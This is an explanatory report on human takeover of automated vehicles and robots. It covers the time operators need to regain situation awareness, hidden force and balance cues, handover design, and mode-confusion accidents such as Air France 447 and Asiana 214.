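The Karlsruhe participants took 28 seconds to choose a label, which takes little effort to enter, while Mutzenich's viewers chose a direction in under six. This is partly because the times cover the whole task. The Karlsruhe participants had a dashboard full of vehicle data, although they rated most of it as irrelevant and gave only the front view top marks. Schrank and colleagues attribute the differences between their own scenarios partly to the length of the clips and the kind of input each one required. The table therefore shows how long a vehicle might wait for help, and only part of that wait is the time the person needs to understand the scene.

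The figures are probably too low in one respect, because by the end of both experiments people were dealing with problems they had already solved. The DLR team walked participants through all three scenarios before the test and then gave them each scenario three times. The Karlsruhe participants also saw each street three times, and they got faster over the 18 trials. Neither team scored whether the instructions were correct, so nobody can tell from these results how many quick answers were mistakes.

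### Driving from a distance

Remote driving should require more awareness than remote assistance, because the operator has to keep track of the road continuously. *Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop* (Reisinger, 2025), also from DLR, reports the experiment that addresses this most directly. In a simulator, 47 people took over cars in city traffic. Reisinger varied the lead time, the complexity of the traffic and whether the video included extra information from the car's sensors.

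More complex traffic made people do worse on every measure. Extra lead time helped most when the traffic was complex, and the sensor information helped too. A 2026 conference talk by Reisinger, Wilbrink and colleagues, also called *Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop*, presented an experiment with the same design and number of participants. DLR has kept the full thesis internal, and the public summaries of the thesis and talk do not give the lead times in seconds.

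People probably make sense of a quiet street early, so extra time adds little, while on a crowded street they still have more to take in. If so, any single figure for the time a remote driver needs will be too long for some scenes and too short for others.

In *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles*, a Swedish study by Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues (2023), 15 people recruited within the truck maker Scania looked after ten simulated trucks. When a bathtub blocked part of the road, the operator gave the truck permission to cross the side line. When a water puddle confused the sensors, the operator moved to a second workstation with a wheel and pedals and drove the truck through it. DLR's assistants had dealt with a puddle by giving clearance. How much an operator has to understand therefore depends partly on whether the system's designer has them approve a solution to a given problem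 or drive the vehicle themselves.

Andersson and colleagues did not time the operators, but they recorded what went wrong. Several people missed incoming alarms. Those who drove complained of a narrow field of view, and the other camera pictures were back at the first workstation. Participants described switching between monitoring, assisting and driving as a natural part of the job, although the team had expected it to be effortful, or at least slow. Some participants were already bored, though they had worked for only an hour and a half.

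Remote driving could be easier to start than remote assistance in one respect. A driver can creep forward and learn from how the picture changes, whereas an assistant who approves a complete manoeuvre has to judge it in advance. The vehicle's obstacle detection offsets the assistant's disadvantage if it is working, but the assistant may have joined because it isn't. No published experiment seems to have compared the two roles in the same scene with operators who had not been watching it.

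### Robots away from the road

The older evidence on robots concerns operators who drove them throughout a mission. For *Moonlight in Miami* (2004), Burke, Murphy and colleagues analyzed recordings of what five operators and their teammates said during a 16-hour disaster-response exercise. The operators spent significantly more time gathering information about the robot and its surroundings than navigating. They had difficulty fitting the robot's view into their understanding of the site, so they asked teammates who were there, which an operator in a distant control room may not be able to do.

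Mutzenich and colleagues cite other studies in which operators spent up to 30% of their time solely on gaining or regaining awareness. These figures are shares of a whole mission, so they can't be converted into the time a newcomer needs. But they suggest that an operator may have to regain awareness whenever the robot moves somewhere new.

Newer work has not filled the gap. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) studies people remotely supervising a simulated robot. It cites search-and-rescue trials in which operators helped by redirecting robots to areas the robots had missed, and other research linking task switching to errors and delays. An operator who intervenes before understanding the situation can therefore make it worse.

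There seem to be no published measurements of how long people need when they take over a jammed robot arm or a fallen humanoid they have not been watching. The times from vehicle experiments are probably too low for these cases, because almost everyone in those experiments could drive and knew how a car moves and what a road normally looks like. That knowledge is little help to someone who has to work out how a robot arm's joints have folded.

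### Robots that wait because nobody has noticed

In the desk experiments, each request appeared in front of someone ready to deal with it. An operator responsible for several robots may be busy with another robot, or may not realise that one needs help.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) argued that any estimate of how many unmanned aircraft one person can control has to include three kinds of waiting time. An aircraft waits while the operator reorients and gives it instructions, while it queues behind other aircraft, and while the operator has lost awareness of it.

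Crandall (2009) describes two quantities in earlier models of this kind of work. Neglect time (N) is how many seconds a vehicle is expected to perform acceptably without an operator, and interaction time (I) is how many seconds the operator must then spend on it. Each vehicle occupies the operator for I seconds out of every N + I, so one person can serve at most (N + I)/I vehicles.

Suppose a robot works alone for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help. One operator can look after at most 330/30, or 11, robots. If the operator also needs 30 seconds to get their bearings each time, each interaction takes 60 seconds and the limit falls to 360/60, or 6. Both limits assume that no two robots need help at the same time.

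Lost awareness has a different effect, because an operator who hasn't noticed a stopped robot spends no time on it. With 30 seconds of help per cycle and no other delay, the robot is stopped for 30 seconds in every 330, or 9% of the time. If it also goes unnoticed for a minute in each cycle, it is stopped for 90 seconds in every 390, or 23% of the time. The operator would be no busier and might think everything was going well.

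These waits also depend on the operator's workload. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) used data from an experiment in which 74 people controlled a mixed team of simulated vehicles, and found that vehicles waited longer for attention when operators were busier. Giving an operator one more vehicle can therefore lengthen the wait for all the others. Adding the relationship between workload and waiting to a computer model made it reproduce the results more accurately and improved its predictions for other combinations of vehicles.

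The off-road trials suggest a low limit on how many vehicles one operator can control. Scholtz concluded that one operator could control two, in both arid and wooded terrain. An operator could also do a different task while looking after one vehicle, but would then need a way to keep track of what the vehicle was doing.

### What makes a scene slower to understand

No study establishes a formula that predicts how the time operators need in a scene they have not been watching grows with the number of moving objects, the unfamiliarity of the place or any other factor. The experiments suggest which factors matter and, in a few cases, roughly how much.

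Scenes with more moving objects are harder, as Reisinger found with complex traffic. In Karlsruhe, people took longer with some clips the first time they dealt with them, especially clips that included pedestrians or other vulnerable road users. In the Delft study, after twenty seconds, viewers correctly judged the speeds of about 3.2 cars when there were four and about 4.0 when there were six. People may be able to follow only a few objects at once, in which case knowing which ones to ignore would help more than watching a crowded scene for longer. But two data points are too few to establish how performance changes with the number of cars, and some of the correct answers were lucky guesses.

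The number of moving objects is also a crude measure. One child running towards a robot matters more than ten people walking away from it, but an operator who has just arrived may have to watch all eleven briefly to find that out.

Repetition made people faster in both the Karlsruhe experiment and Mutzenich's. The Karlsruhe participants saw the same streets again, so they could have become faster by remembering either the streets or how to use the desk. Mutzenich's viewers saw a new scene every time and still became roughly a tenth faster over 30 clips, which must come from practice at the task. Nobody seems to have tested equally practiced operators on both familiar and unfamiliar streets, or on both familiar and unfamiliar robot models.

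Unfamiliarity with a place probably matters most when the decision depends on something the video doesn't show. An operator can see that a puddle is harmless without knowing the town, but local knowledge would help with choosing a detour.

Scholtz's results show the largest difference of any here, 29 seconds with a reported cause and 162 seconds without. Looking harder at a scene doesn't always tell an operator what happened earlier. Mutzenich's clips included a railway crossing, where a stopped car may only have to wait, and participants had to consider whether a problem would clear in the next few seconds. A still picture can be consistent with both a temporary stop and a permanent obstruction, and the time needed to tell them apart depends on what happens in the street, however quick the operator is.

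DLR's assistants took 17 seconds less to clear a vehicle to continue than to set waypoints. The Karlsruhe participants took 8 seconds less to label an obstacle, although that difference could be due to chance. Much of the gap is probably time spent entering the instruction.

### One robot failure, from alert to first safe command

Suppose the delivery robot that stopped on a pavement, with a dark shape in front of its wheels, reports that its path is blocked. The operator is at their desk and has no other robot to deal with. The shape turns out to be a rucksack, and the operator plots a short path round it. The timeline below ends when the operator confirms that path.

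| Stage | Seconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert and accept it | 7 | Measured: DLR's assistants, simulated vehicles |
| Wait for the video to appear | 2 | Assumed |
| Work out which way the robot and its cameras are facing | 5 | Assumed |
| Find the people nearby and see where they are going | 7–12 | Borrowed from driving: Delft viewers, motorway traffic |
| Recognise the rucksack and choose a way round it | 6 | Measured: Mutzenich's viewers, stopped car on a monitor |
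| Plot the path | 8 | Measured indirectly: extra time for waypoints over labels in Karlsruhe |
| Look at the pavement again and confirm | 2 | Assumed |
| **Total** | **37–42** | |

About half of the total comes from measurements of remote operation, none of which involved a delivery robot. The figure borrowed from Delft is particularly doubtful because pedestrians move more slowly than cars but change direction more freely.

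Adding up the stages also assumes that they happen one after another. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021), ten people described driving videos in their own words and mixed what was happening with what might happen next. Mutzenich's viewers must also have looked round the scene during the six seconds they took to decide. If the operator checks for people entirely within those six seconds, the total falls to 30 seconds.

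After the operator accepts the alert, the stages add up to 30–35 seconds. This is close to the 36 seconds that people in Karlsruhe took to set waypoints, but the agreement is weak evidence because eight of the seconds in the total come from that experiment. DLR's assistants took 51 seconds on average. Individual attempts had a standard deviation of 14 seconds, so if they followed a bell curve, about one in six took longer than 65 seconds.

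The total depends far more on what the robot can report than on any of the small assumptions. Scholtz's operators took 29 seconds to gain awareness when they knew that a plan had failed, and 162 seconds when they knew only that the robot needed help. Using these times for the three middle stages, in which the operator works out where the robot is facing, who is nearby and what to do, gives totals of 48 seconds and 181 seconds (about three minutes).

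The operator could decide much sooner to leave the robot where it is. They only need to have recognised a pavement with people on it, which might take ten seconds from the alert. If the robot is safe there, they then have time for everything else in the table. If it had stopped on a tram line, they might have to move it before they knew what the dark shape was.

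## Force, contact and balance that video does not show

The operator who plotted a path round the rucksack could get nearly all the information they needed from the video. But when the robot arm got stuck lifting a cup out of a sink, the video didn't show how hard the fingers were squeezing or whether the handle had caught on the tap behind it.

### What a camera leaves out

| Hidden state | What the picture may show | What could measure it |
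|---|---|---|
| Grip force | A soft object flattening; a hard one looks the same at any force | Fingertip sensors, motor current |
| Slip | The object shifting, once it has already started to slide | Fingertip sensors |
| Contact behind an object | The arm stopping or the object turning for no visible reason | Force sensors in the joints, touch-sensitive skin |
| Load on a joint | The joint lagging behind its command | Motor current, force sensors in the joints |
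| Where a legged robot's weight lies | A lean, often too late to correct | Force sensors in the feet, motion sensors |

Motor current is a rough gauge of force because an electric motor draws more current the harder it pushes. *DexTeleop-0* (2026) describes a system that corrects a robot hand's grip using either touch sensors or estimates from motor current. The motor also draws current to overcome friction inside the joint, so a light touch is hard to detect from current.

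Touch sensors cover only part of a robot. In *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation*, Graves, Kong and colleagues (2026) had pairs of people use two humanoid robots to lift and flip a crate. The robots had sensors on their fingers and palms, but 29% of the contact time involved parts without sensors, such as the wrists and forearms.

### Probing takes time

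An operator with no force readings has to infer force from other signs, such as a sponge flattening between the fingers or a joint drawing more current than usual. If that isn't enough, they can move the arm a few millimetres, see what happens and try another direction. Each attempt has to be gentle, since the operator doesn't yet know what the arm is pressing against. If an attempt takes three seconds, trying four directions adds twelve seconds to the takeover.

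Average completion times can hide this problem. *HapCompass* (2026) tested a device that lets operators feel the direction of a contact force. In a task that involved probing with a piece of spaghetti, people succeeded 60% of the time with the device and 42.5% with a controller-based alternative. Average completion times were shorter with the alternative, but they covered only successful trials. Many of those successes probably came from people who happened to find a clear path on the first try and didn't need to probe again.

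In *ViHaTeleop*, Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave nine people rings that vibrated more strongly as the robot's fingertips pressed harder. With the rings, people's success rate at moving an egg into a bowl rose from 67% to 80%, and their average time fell from 27.1 to 23.6 seconds. When they passed a container from one robot hand to the other, success rose from 51% to 67%, but the time also rose, from 21.6 to 30.4 seconds.

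Zhu and colleagues suggest that vibration reduces retries by confirming contact, but that people spend time interpreting each signal in tasks with several contacts. This explanation is plausible but not established, because none of the differences for individual tasks was statistically significant.

### Matching the operator's posture to the robot's

An operator can also make the robot drop what it is holding when they take control. Many systems track the operator's hand with a glove or camera and make the robot's hand copy it. If the robot is gripping a drill and the operator's fingers are open, the first command after the switch opens the robot's hand.

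*Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) tested takeovers with a drill and a bread clip, in 30 trials for each task and method. The operator first used the robot to grasp the object, then let the automation run and took over three times. When control passed directly, the robot often dropped the tool or released the drill's trigger. It kept its grip in nearly all trials when it started from its own posture and copied only the movements the operator made after the switch. Two other methods based on changes in position had trouble with pinch grips and drifted during fast motion, so the result depends on how the system translates the operator's movements.

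In a similar solution from *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), the operator presses a pedal to take over, and the first command is the robot hand's current pose. *EgoWild2Dex* (2026) adds a check before the takeover, passing control only when the operator's arm and hand postures are both close enough to the robot's.

Other systems have leader arms, which the operator moves by hand and the robot copies. In *I3L* (2026), motors keep the leader arms in the robot's posture while the automation runs, so the operator can take hold and start immediately. In another set-up, commands shift gradually from the automation to the operator over two seconds.

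Those two seconds are about as long as Gold's drivers took to make their first input, and they begin only after the operator has decided to act. A gradual shift can also cause a collision. If the automation is steering left around a cup and the operator is steering right, the average of the two commands leads straight into the cup. Lining up the postures first avoids this, but the robot has to hold still in the meantime.

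### Does it help to feel the force?

Most trials of force feedback involve people who are in control throughout. These trials show whether feedback improves handling, but they provide only indirect evidence about whether it would shorten a takeover.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Haptic Interfaces on Task Performance* (Nitsch and Färber, 2013) combined 32 studies of haptic interfaces, which let operators feel forces or vibrations. The interfaces improved both task success and completion time. In pooled results from 58 studies with 1,104 people, force feedback, in which motors push back against the operator's hand, raised success by 0.75 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for vibration. Force feedback improved completion time by only 0.22 standard deviations, and vibration saved no time.

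Force feedback has a clearer effect on how hard people press. *The Effects of Force Feedback on Surgical Task Performance* combined 21 studies and found that feedback greatly reduced average and peak force but did not change speed. The benefit was smaller when people could see depth, so a better picture may partly compensate for missing force feedback.

*FACTR* (2025) reports one of the larger recent gains from force feedback. People using leader arms with force feedback had a 64.7% higher completion rate and took 37.4% less time than people using unpowered arms. With the unpowered arms, the robot often lost contact with the object it was pushing or lifting. However, the powered arms also supported their own weight, so the gain can't be attributed to force feedback alone. Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. In *Input-gated Bilateral Teleoperation*, Kanai, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025)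 produced force feedback on cheap arms without force sensors.

In the crate experiment, Graves and colleagues compared video alone with video plus fingertip vibration, sound or both. All 32 operators ranked vibration above sound, and 18 thought vibration without sound was the most effective option. But the median completion time was 57.6 seconds with vibration and 55.6 with video alone, and only 19% of operators felt they could tell how much force they were applying. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 45% or more in completion time, so it may have missed a useful benefit. Practice had a clearer effect, cutting the time for the harder flip by about 19% from each block of trials to the next.

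An operator can also see force instead of feeling it. *Now You Feel It, Now You See Me* (2026) tested on-screen force arrows with 15 people. Participants deformed the object in 13% of trials with the arrows and 44% with no force display. They dropped it in 51% of trials with the arrows and 40% without, perhaps because seeing the force made them grip too gently, although this difference could be due to chance.

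### How fast a standing robot tips

A jammed robot arm can usually stay still while the operator works out what is wrong, but a two-legged robot has to keep balancing. Engineers often model it as an inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a stick that pivots at the ground. The further the weight moves from directly above the pivot, the harder gravity pulls it away.

If the weight is at height h and starts at rest with a small sideways offset x₀, its offset after t seconds is

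x(t) = x₀ cosh(t/τ), where τ = √(h/g)

and g is 9.81 m/s². For a weight 1 metre up, the time constant τ is about 0.32 seconds. An offset of 1 centimetre grows to 2.5 centimetres in half a second and 11.5 centimetres in one second. If nothing intervenes, the robot is on the floor before two seconds have passed.

The robot loses its easiest way of recovering even sooner. It can push itself back by shifting pressure towards the edge of its foot, but if the foot extends 10 centimetres to that side, this works only for about the first 0.74 seconds. After that, the robot has to take a step or hold on to something. The drivers in Gold's study needed 0.7 seconds just to look at the road, so a remote operator who has to notice an alert first would be too late to use the foot to recover.

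### Falls at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

In the 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency, remote operators guided robots through disaster-response tasks such as driving a car, using a drill and climbing stairs. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' accounts of what went wrong in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got back up. Operators on all of the top six teams made major errors that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task.

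Several teams used Atlas robots, whose software handled balance itself, so these falls don't show that people are bad at balancing robots. Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that robots fell because they moved too fast. They argue that robots often push or pull themselves over through errors in walking or handling objects. An operator can therefore cause a fall without controlling the robot's balance, for instance by telling it to press too hard on a wall.

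An Atlas robot caught the protective cage around its head on a door frame while stepping sideways in rehearsal. The software detected an unexpected sideways force and kept both feet on the ground instead of lifting one. Atlas also nearly pushed itself over while using a drill. The software detected the growing imbalance and froze the robot, which gave the remote operator enough time to move it back to a safe position.

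Freezing works only if the robot can stand still in its current posture, which may be impossible mid-step. Imbalance is also harder to detect during walking, because the team's measure varies a lot even when nothing is wrong. Atlas also couldn't measure sideways or twisting forces in its feet, so it missed some early signs of a slip.

### Letting the operator feel the robot's balance

In 2019, João Ramos and Sangbae Kim used the operator's reflexes to keep a robot upright. MIT's *Two-legged robot mimics human balance while running and jumping* describes how Ramos wore a vest connected to Little HERMES, a robot with two legs and a torso. When someone hit the robot with a hammer, the vest jerked Ramos in the direction the robot moved. Ramos instinctively resisted, and the robot copied his shift in weight and stayed up.

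Little HERMES is about a third the size of an adult, and a shorter body tips faster. With its centre of mass a third of a metre above the ground, its time constant for tipping would be about 0.18 seconds. Ramos and Kim therefore had to scale the operator's movements to suit the robot. They made the force on the vest proportional to the difference in speed between operator and robot.

IEEE Spectrum's *This MIT Robot Wants to Use Your Reflexes to Walk and Balance* reports that the robot could walk only a short distance, supported by a gantry, and that some attempts at stepping failed. *Human reflexes keep two-legged robot upright* (Yoksoulian, 2019) reports that the operator and robot were side by side with a wired connection, so the operator wasn't really remote. Ramos, the operator, was already linked to the robot when the hammer struck. An operator who took over without already being linked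 might be standing still while the robot was in mid-stride, and would have to match its posture with their whole body.

Later experiments had mixed results. In *Bipedal Robot Walking Control Using Human Whole-Body Dynamic Telelocomotion* (2022), a pilot started, controlled and stopped a simulated robot's walking by feel alone, and took a step to recover when something pushed the robot. In *Dynamic Mobile Manipulation via Whole-Body Bilateral Teleoperation of a Wheeled Humanoid* (2023), the pilot felt a 50-newton push, roughly the weight of five kilograms, when a real robot overshot. The pilot could tell from the push which way forces were acting on the robot, but it did little to steady the robot.

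### Motion feedback in a slow car

Remote drivers also lose the feeling of braking, cornering and bumps. *A Motion for No Motion* (Schippers, Schrank and colleagues, 2025), a study by DLR and Delft University of Technology, tested whether restoring it helps. Twenty people drove a real car round a test track, once from inside the car and twice from a remote station, with the station's motion platform on for one remote drive and off for the other. The speed limit was 11 km/h.

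The platform had no measurable effect on speed, steering or acceleration, or on how well people followed a lane, passed an obstacle, stopped at a line or drove over bumps. It improved their sense of the road surface but not their ratings of workload or situation awareness.

Remote driving was still worse than driving from inside the car. People stopped further from the line, left more room than necessary around the obstacle and rated their workload 70 to 80% higher. Schippers and colleagues think the camera's position probably made it harder to judge the distance to the line, a problem that a moving seat would not fix.

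The delay between car and station was 100 to 400 milliseconds, and some participants noticed that what they felt and what they saw were out of sync. A better platform might have helped, and an experiment with 20 people could have missed a small benefit. But *The Influence of Motion-Cueing, Sound and Vibration Feedback on Driving Behavior* (Zhao, Nybacka and colleagues, 2024) also found no significant improvement from motion cues when 22 people drove a virtual vehicle in a more dynamic scenario.

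The result doesn't apply to a walking robot, because a car on a flat track stays upright whatever the driver feels. It may not apply to fast driving either, since a driver might feel a skid before seeing it. DLR's *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025) says that higher speeds still need research.

### What the robot has to hold itself

A remote person can take over something video doesn't show only if the robot can stay safe until they understand it, so the robot has to keep its own balance. On the second day of the finals, Atkeson's team lost contact with Atlas for at least six minutes while it stood in front of the stairs, and the robot didn't fall. Another team's robot, CHIMP, apparently lost its connection while driving and crashed the car, although it could have been programmed to stop.

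The robot should also keep its grip during the handover and open its hand only when the operator deliberately tells it to. It should limit its contact forces, because an operator who has just arrived doesn't know what the arm is touching. *Stiffness Copilot* (2026) tested an arm that adjusts how firmly it resists being pushed off course. The 18 users pressed less hard with it than with a permanently stiff arm, and succeeded more often in two of three tasks.

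Automatic help with contact isn't always better. In *DexTeleop-0*, novices using the system's corrections picked up a peg every time but inserted it in 52% of attempts, compared with 64% with a simpler force-tracking method.

While the robot holds its posture and grip, the operator can take over the decisions that depend on understanding the scene. With the cup stuck in the sink, they can work out that the handle has caught on the tap, choose which way to move the cup, or decide to let go of it. Their time may be limited, because a motor can heat up while it holds a load. Atlas's forearm motors sometimes overheated and shut down automatically, so the operator also needs to know how long the arm can keep holding the cup.

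## Accidents in which operators misread what the automation was doing

A robot that keeps its own balance and grip gives the operator time to think, as long as the operator knows which tasks the robot is still doing. Airline pilots have sometimes been wrong about what their automation was still doing, and investigators have reconstructed some of the resulting crashes almost second by second.

### One push of a joystick

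Mode confusion means believing that the automation is in a mode it is not in. It causes trouble when the same control does different things in different modes. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of someone who presses the power button on a universal remote to turn on the DVD player and turns off the television instead.

Suppose a delivery robot has stopped 1.5 metres from a cardboard box. The operator pushes the joystick forward for two seconds, which would normally move the robot two metres.

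| Mode | How the robot treats the push | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Turn the wheels forward | The robot drives into the box |
| Assisted | Go forward if the way is clear | The robot stops short of the box |
| Autonomous | Resume the planned route | The robot steers round the box and keeps going after the operator lets go |

An operator who expects assisted mode will hit the box if the robot is in direct mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* treats such errors as a joint breakdown between person and machine, because they require that the person has lost track of the mode and that the machine responds differently to the same input in different modes.

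On an empty pavement, the robot would have moved the same way in direct and assisted mode, so the push would not have shown the operator which mode was active. Mode confusion can therefore go unnoticed until the difference between the modes matters. The mode can also change without any action by the operator. For instance, if an obstacle sensor fails, the robot might switch from assisted to direct mode just as it requests help.

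A driver who doesn't notice that the steering assistance has switched itself off may have very little time to correct the mistake. Suppose worn lane markings cause the assistance to switch off at 120 km/h, while the car is pointing half a degree away from the line of the road. The car drifts sideways at about 0.29 metres per second and, with 0.85 metres to spare on that side, leaves its lane after 2.9 seconds. The average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' review is about the same, but most of those drivers had an alert to respond to.

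### What pilots knew about their modes

In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods tested how well airline pilots understood the automation of the Boeing 737-300. Twenty pilots flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service, and the other six were finishing their training on it.

Most of the pilots managed the routine tasks easily. But when the researchers asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 left out the vital step of disconnecting the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically. At that speed it is still pushing the thrust levers forward, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they may advance again. Seven pilots did not know how to switch off the mode that was flying the approach, which they would have to do immediately if a controller told them to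 turn away from another aircraft.

The researchers also made a guidance signal fail during the descent. Its indicator vanished from the display the pilots were looking at, and some took several minutes to notice.

The pilots described the abandoned take-off rather than performing it, and two said they would have held the levers back by hand, so some of the 16 might have coped in a real aircraft. The test still shows that people can operate automation successfully every day without knowing what it will do in an unusual situation. Some of these pilots could recite how a mode worked but could not apply that knowledge during the flight.

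Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings later wrote about "automation surprises", in which the automation does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they expected. Mode confusion can lead to one, but only once the aircraft behaves in a way the crew does not expect.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009. The captain went to rest soon after two in the morning, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Minutes later, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after that, killing all 228 people on board.

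The false speed readings also switched the flight-control law, the rules the computers use to turn stick movements into movements of the aircraft, from normal to alternate. In normal law, the computers prevent a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Alternate law lacked this protection, so pulling back on the stick could now stall the aircraft.

The times below come from the final report by BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau.

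| Time since disconnection | What the crew could see or hear | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Autopilot alarm; displayed speed starts to collapse | The flying pilot took the stick and raised the nose |
| 5 s | Brief stall warning | The second pilot asked, "What is that?" |
| 11 s | False speeds, then a series of fault messages | The second pilot said, "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 s | Left-hand speed display correct again | The second pilot had asked the flying pilot several times to descend |
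| 46 s | Continuous stall warning, lasting 54 s | The flying pilot applied full thrust and raised the nose |
| About 61 s | All three speed displays correct | The flying pilot kept raising the nose |
| 97 s | Rapid descent, about 10,000 feet a minute | The captain returned |

The instruments showed that the aircraft was climbing, which the second pilot pointed out, but not why the autopilot had disconnected. The fault messages listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and the change of flight control law, but none identified the speed readings as the problem. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum.

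The pilots' beliefs are less certain, because BEA had to infer them from recordings. The second pilot correctly called out the change of control law, but the flying pilot may not have understood what it meant and may have shared a common belief that this aircraft could not stall. He may instead have feared flying too fast. Fifty-one seconds after the continuous stall warning began, he said he had the impression "we have speed" and then cut the thrust to idle.

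The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot how to steer, may have added to the confusion. The bars vanished and reappeared several times. Before the failure they had shown how to hold the cruising altitude, but shortly before the continuous stall warning they returned in a mode set to climb at 1,400 feet a minute. Neither pilot mentioned the change. BEA thinks the flying pilot may have followed the bars, believing they would keep the aircraft level.

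The takeover time was short, with the pilot moving the stick within about four seconds. BEA attributes the roughness of that first input partly to startle, a brief involuntary reaction to a sudden stimulus. The crew recognised the speed problem after about 11 seconds. They never identified the stall, although the continuous warning began 3 minutes and 37 seconds before impact.

The warning became misleading. When the measured speeds fell very low, the computers rejected the readings and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct action, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the flying pilot responded by raising the nose, which silenced it.

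The captain's position was the closest to a remote operator's, though he had left the cockpit only about ten minutes earlier. When he returned, the aircraft was near the altitude at which he had left it, and the stall warning stopped within seconds. The co-pilots could tell him only that they had lost control and had tried everything. BEA concluded that he needed to ask them for the sequence of events, but the urgency prevented it. He did not identify the stall in the remaining 2 minutes and 46 seconds either, but by then it was probably too late to recover.

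### Asiana 214

The automation was working on the Boeing 777 that crashed at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains how the crew turned off the automation's speed control without realising it. Three of the 291 passengers died.

A captain in training was flying, an instructor was monitoring him, and a third pilot was observing. The aircraft was too high on its approach. To descend faster, the trainee selected a mode that takes the aircraft to a chosen altitude. But he had already set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so the automation began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into its HOLD mode, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot puts them and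 does not control speed.

The word HOLD appeared in green on a display in front of each pilot, but none of the three noticed. They could also see the airspeed, the thrust levers, and the lights beside the runway that show whether an aircraft is too high or too low.

All three survived and told investigators that they had expected the autothrottle to maintain the selected speed. Cox's *Automation exceptions and flight path management* explains why this was a reasonable mistake. The 777's autothrottle normally switches itself on if the speed gets too low, but not in HOLD. Boeing's manual was unclear about this exception, and the training slides omitted it. Many other 777 pilots did not know about it. Claims Journal's *Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn’t Understand to Idle* (2013) reports that similar behaviour in a Boeing 787 surprised a US government pilot on a test flight in 2010.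 However, one instructor had taught the exception to his students, including the trainee on flight 214. Like some of Sarter and Woods's pilots, the trainee had apparently heard about it but did not use the knowledge when it was needed.

The time the crew took to correct the mistake depends on where the clock starts.

| Start of the clock | Time until a pilot added thrust |
|---|---|
| Thrust levers reach idle | 70 s |
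| Speed falls below the selected 137 knots | 28 s |
| Runway lights all show "too low" | About 10 s |
| Low-speed alarm sounds | 4 s |

The first two figures are from Cox. The third is an estimate based on heights and descent rates in *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), and the last is from the Los Angeles Times (2014) account of an NTSB animation.

For the first 42 seconds, the mistake could not be detected from the aircraft's speed, because the aircraft was flying faster than the selected speed and an autothrottle that was controlling speed would also have kept the engines at idle. At 500 feet the speed was exactly right and the height nearly so, but the engines were still at idle and the aircraft was descending too fast. The autothrottle's failure to add power would have shown that it was not controlling the speed only after that point.

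A takeover time of four seconds, which would be ordinary for a driver in a simulator, was too long here because the aircraft was already below 100 feet and its engines needed time to build up thrust.

The crew also came close to correcting the problem by accident. According to the NTSB investigators' slides, switching off both pilots' flight directors at once would have made the autothrottle control the speed again. The crew switched off only one.

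Manuals contributed in a similar way to the 2009 crash of a Turkish Airlines 737 near Amsterdam. Dekker (2023) argues that the crew's training could have led them to believe that the faulty left height sensor did not matter, since the autopilot in use relied on the right one. But the autothrottle was still using the left sensor, and neither the pilots' training nor their documentation mentioned this.

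### What accident reports can and can't show

These investigations provide strong evidence of how mode confusion can lead to a crash, but they don't show how often it does. If crews missed a mode change on one flight in a hundred, there would be 100,000 missed changes in ten million flights. If those flights included ten crashes, nine of them after a missed change, mode confusion would appear in 90% of the accident reports, yet only about one missed change in 11,000 would have led to a crash. That rate can't be calculated from the ten reports alone because they leave out the flights that landed safely.

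When investigators look at other flights, the crew's behaviour often seems less unusual. BEA studied earlier losses of speed readings at cruising altitude and found that crews never applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. Nearly all the crews who heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant. The Asiana crew should have abandoned their unstable approach at 500 feet, but Lacagnina quotes an industry estimate that crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches to landing.

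Hindsight also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. The crew of flight 214 had closer to ten seconds of obvious warning, though Cox finds it hard to understand why nobody acted in 28 seconds with the runway in full view. A speed one knot below target is unremarkable, and the instructor said they were on the correct path about five seconds before the lights turned fully red.

*Perspectives on Human Error* argues that investigators tend to stop looking for causes once they find a person who could have acted differently. The BEA and NTSB went further and examined training, manuals and cockpit design, so their reports are useful to people who design takeovers.

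### Does "loss of situation awareness" explain an accident?

Investigators often say that a crew lost situation awareness. In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, safety researcher Dekker (2015) reports that 85% of Australian accident investigators' reports in 1996 referred to it. Dekker argues that the phrase only means that investigators now know more than the crew did then. After any crash, someone can point to a fact the crew missed, call that a loss of awareness and present it as the cause.

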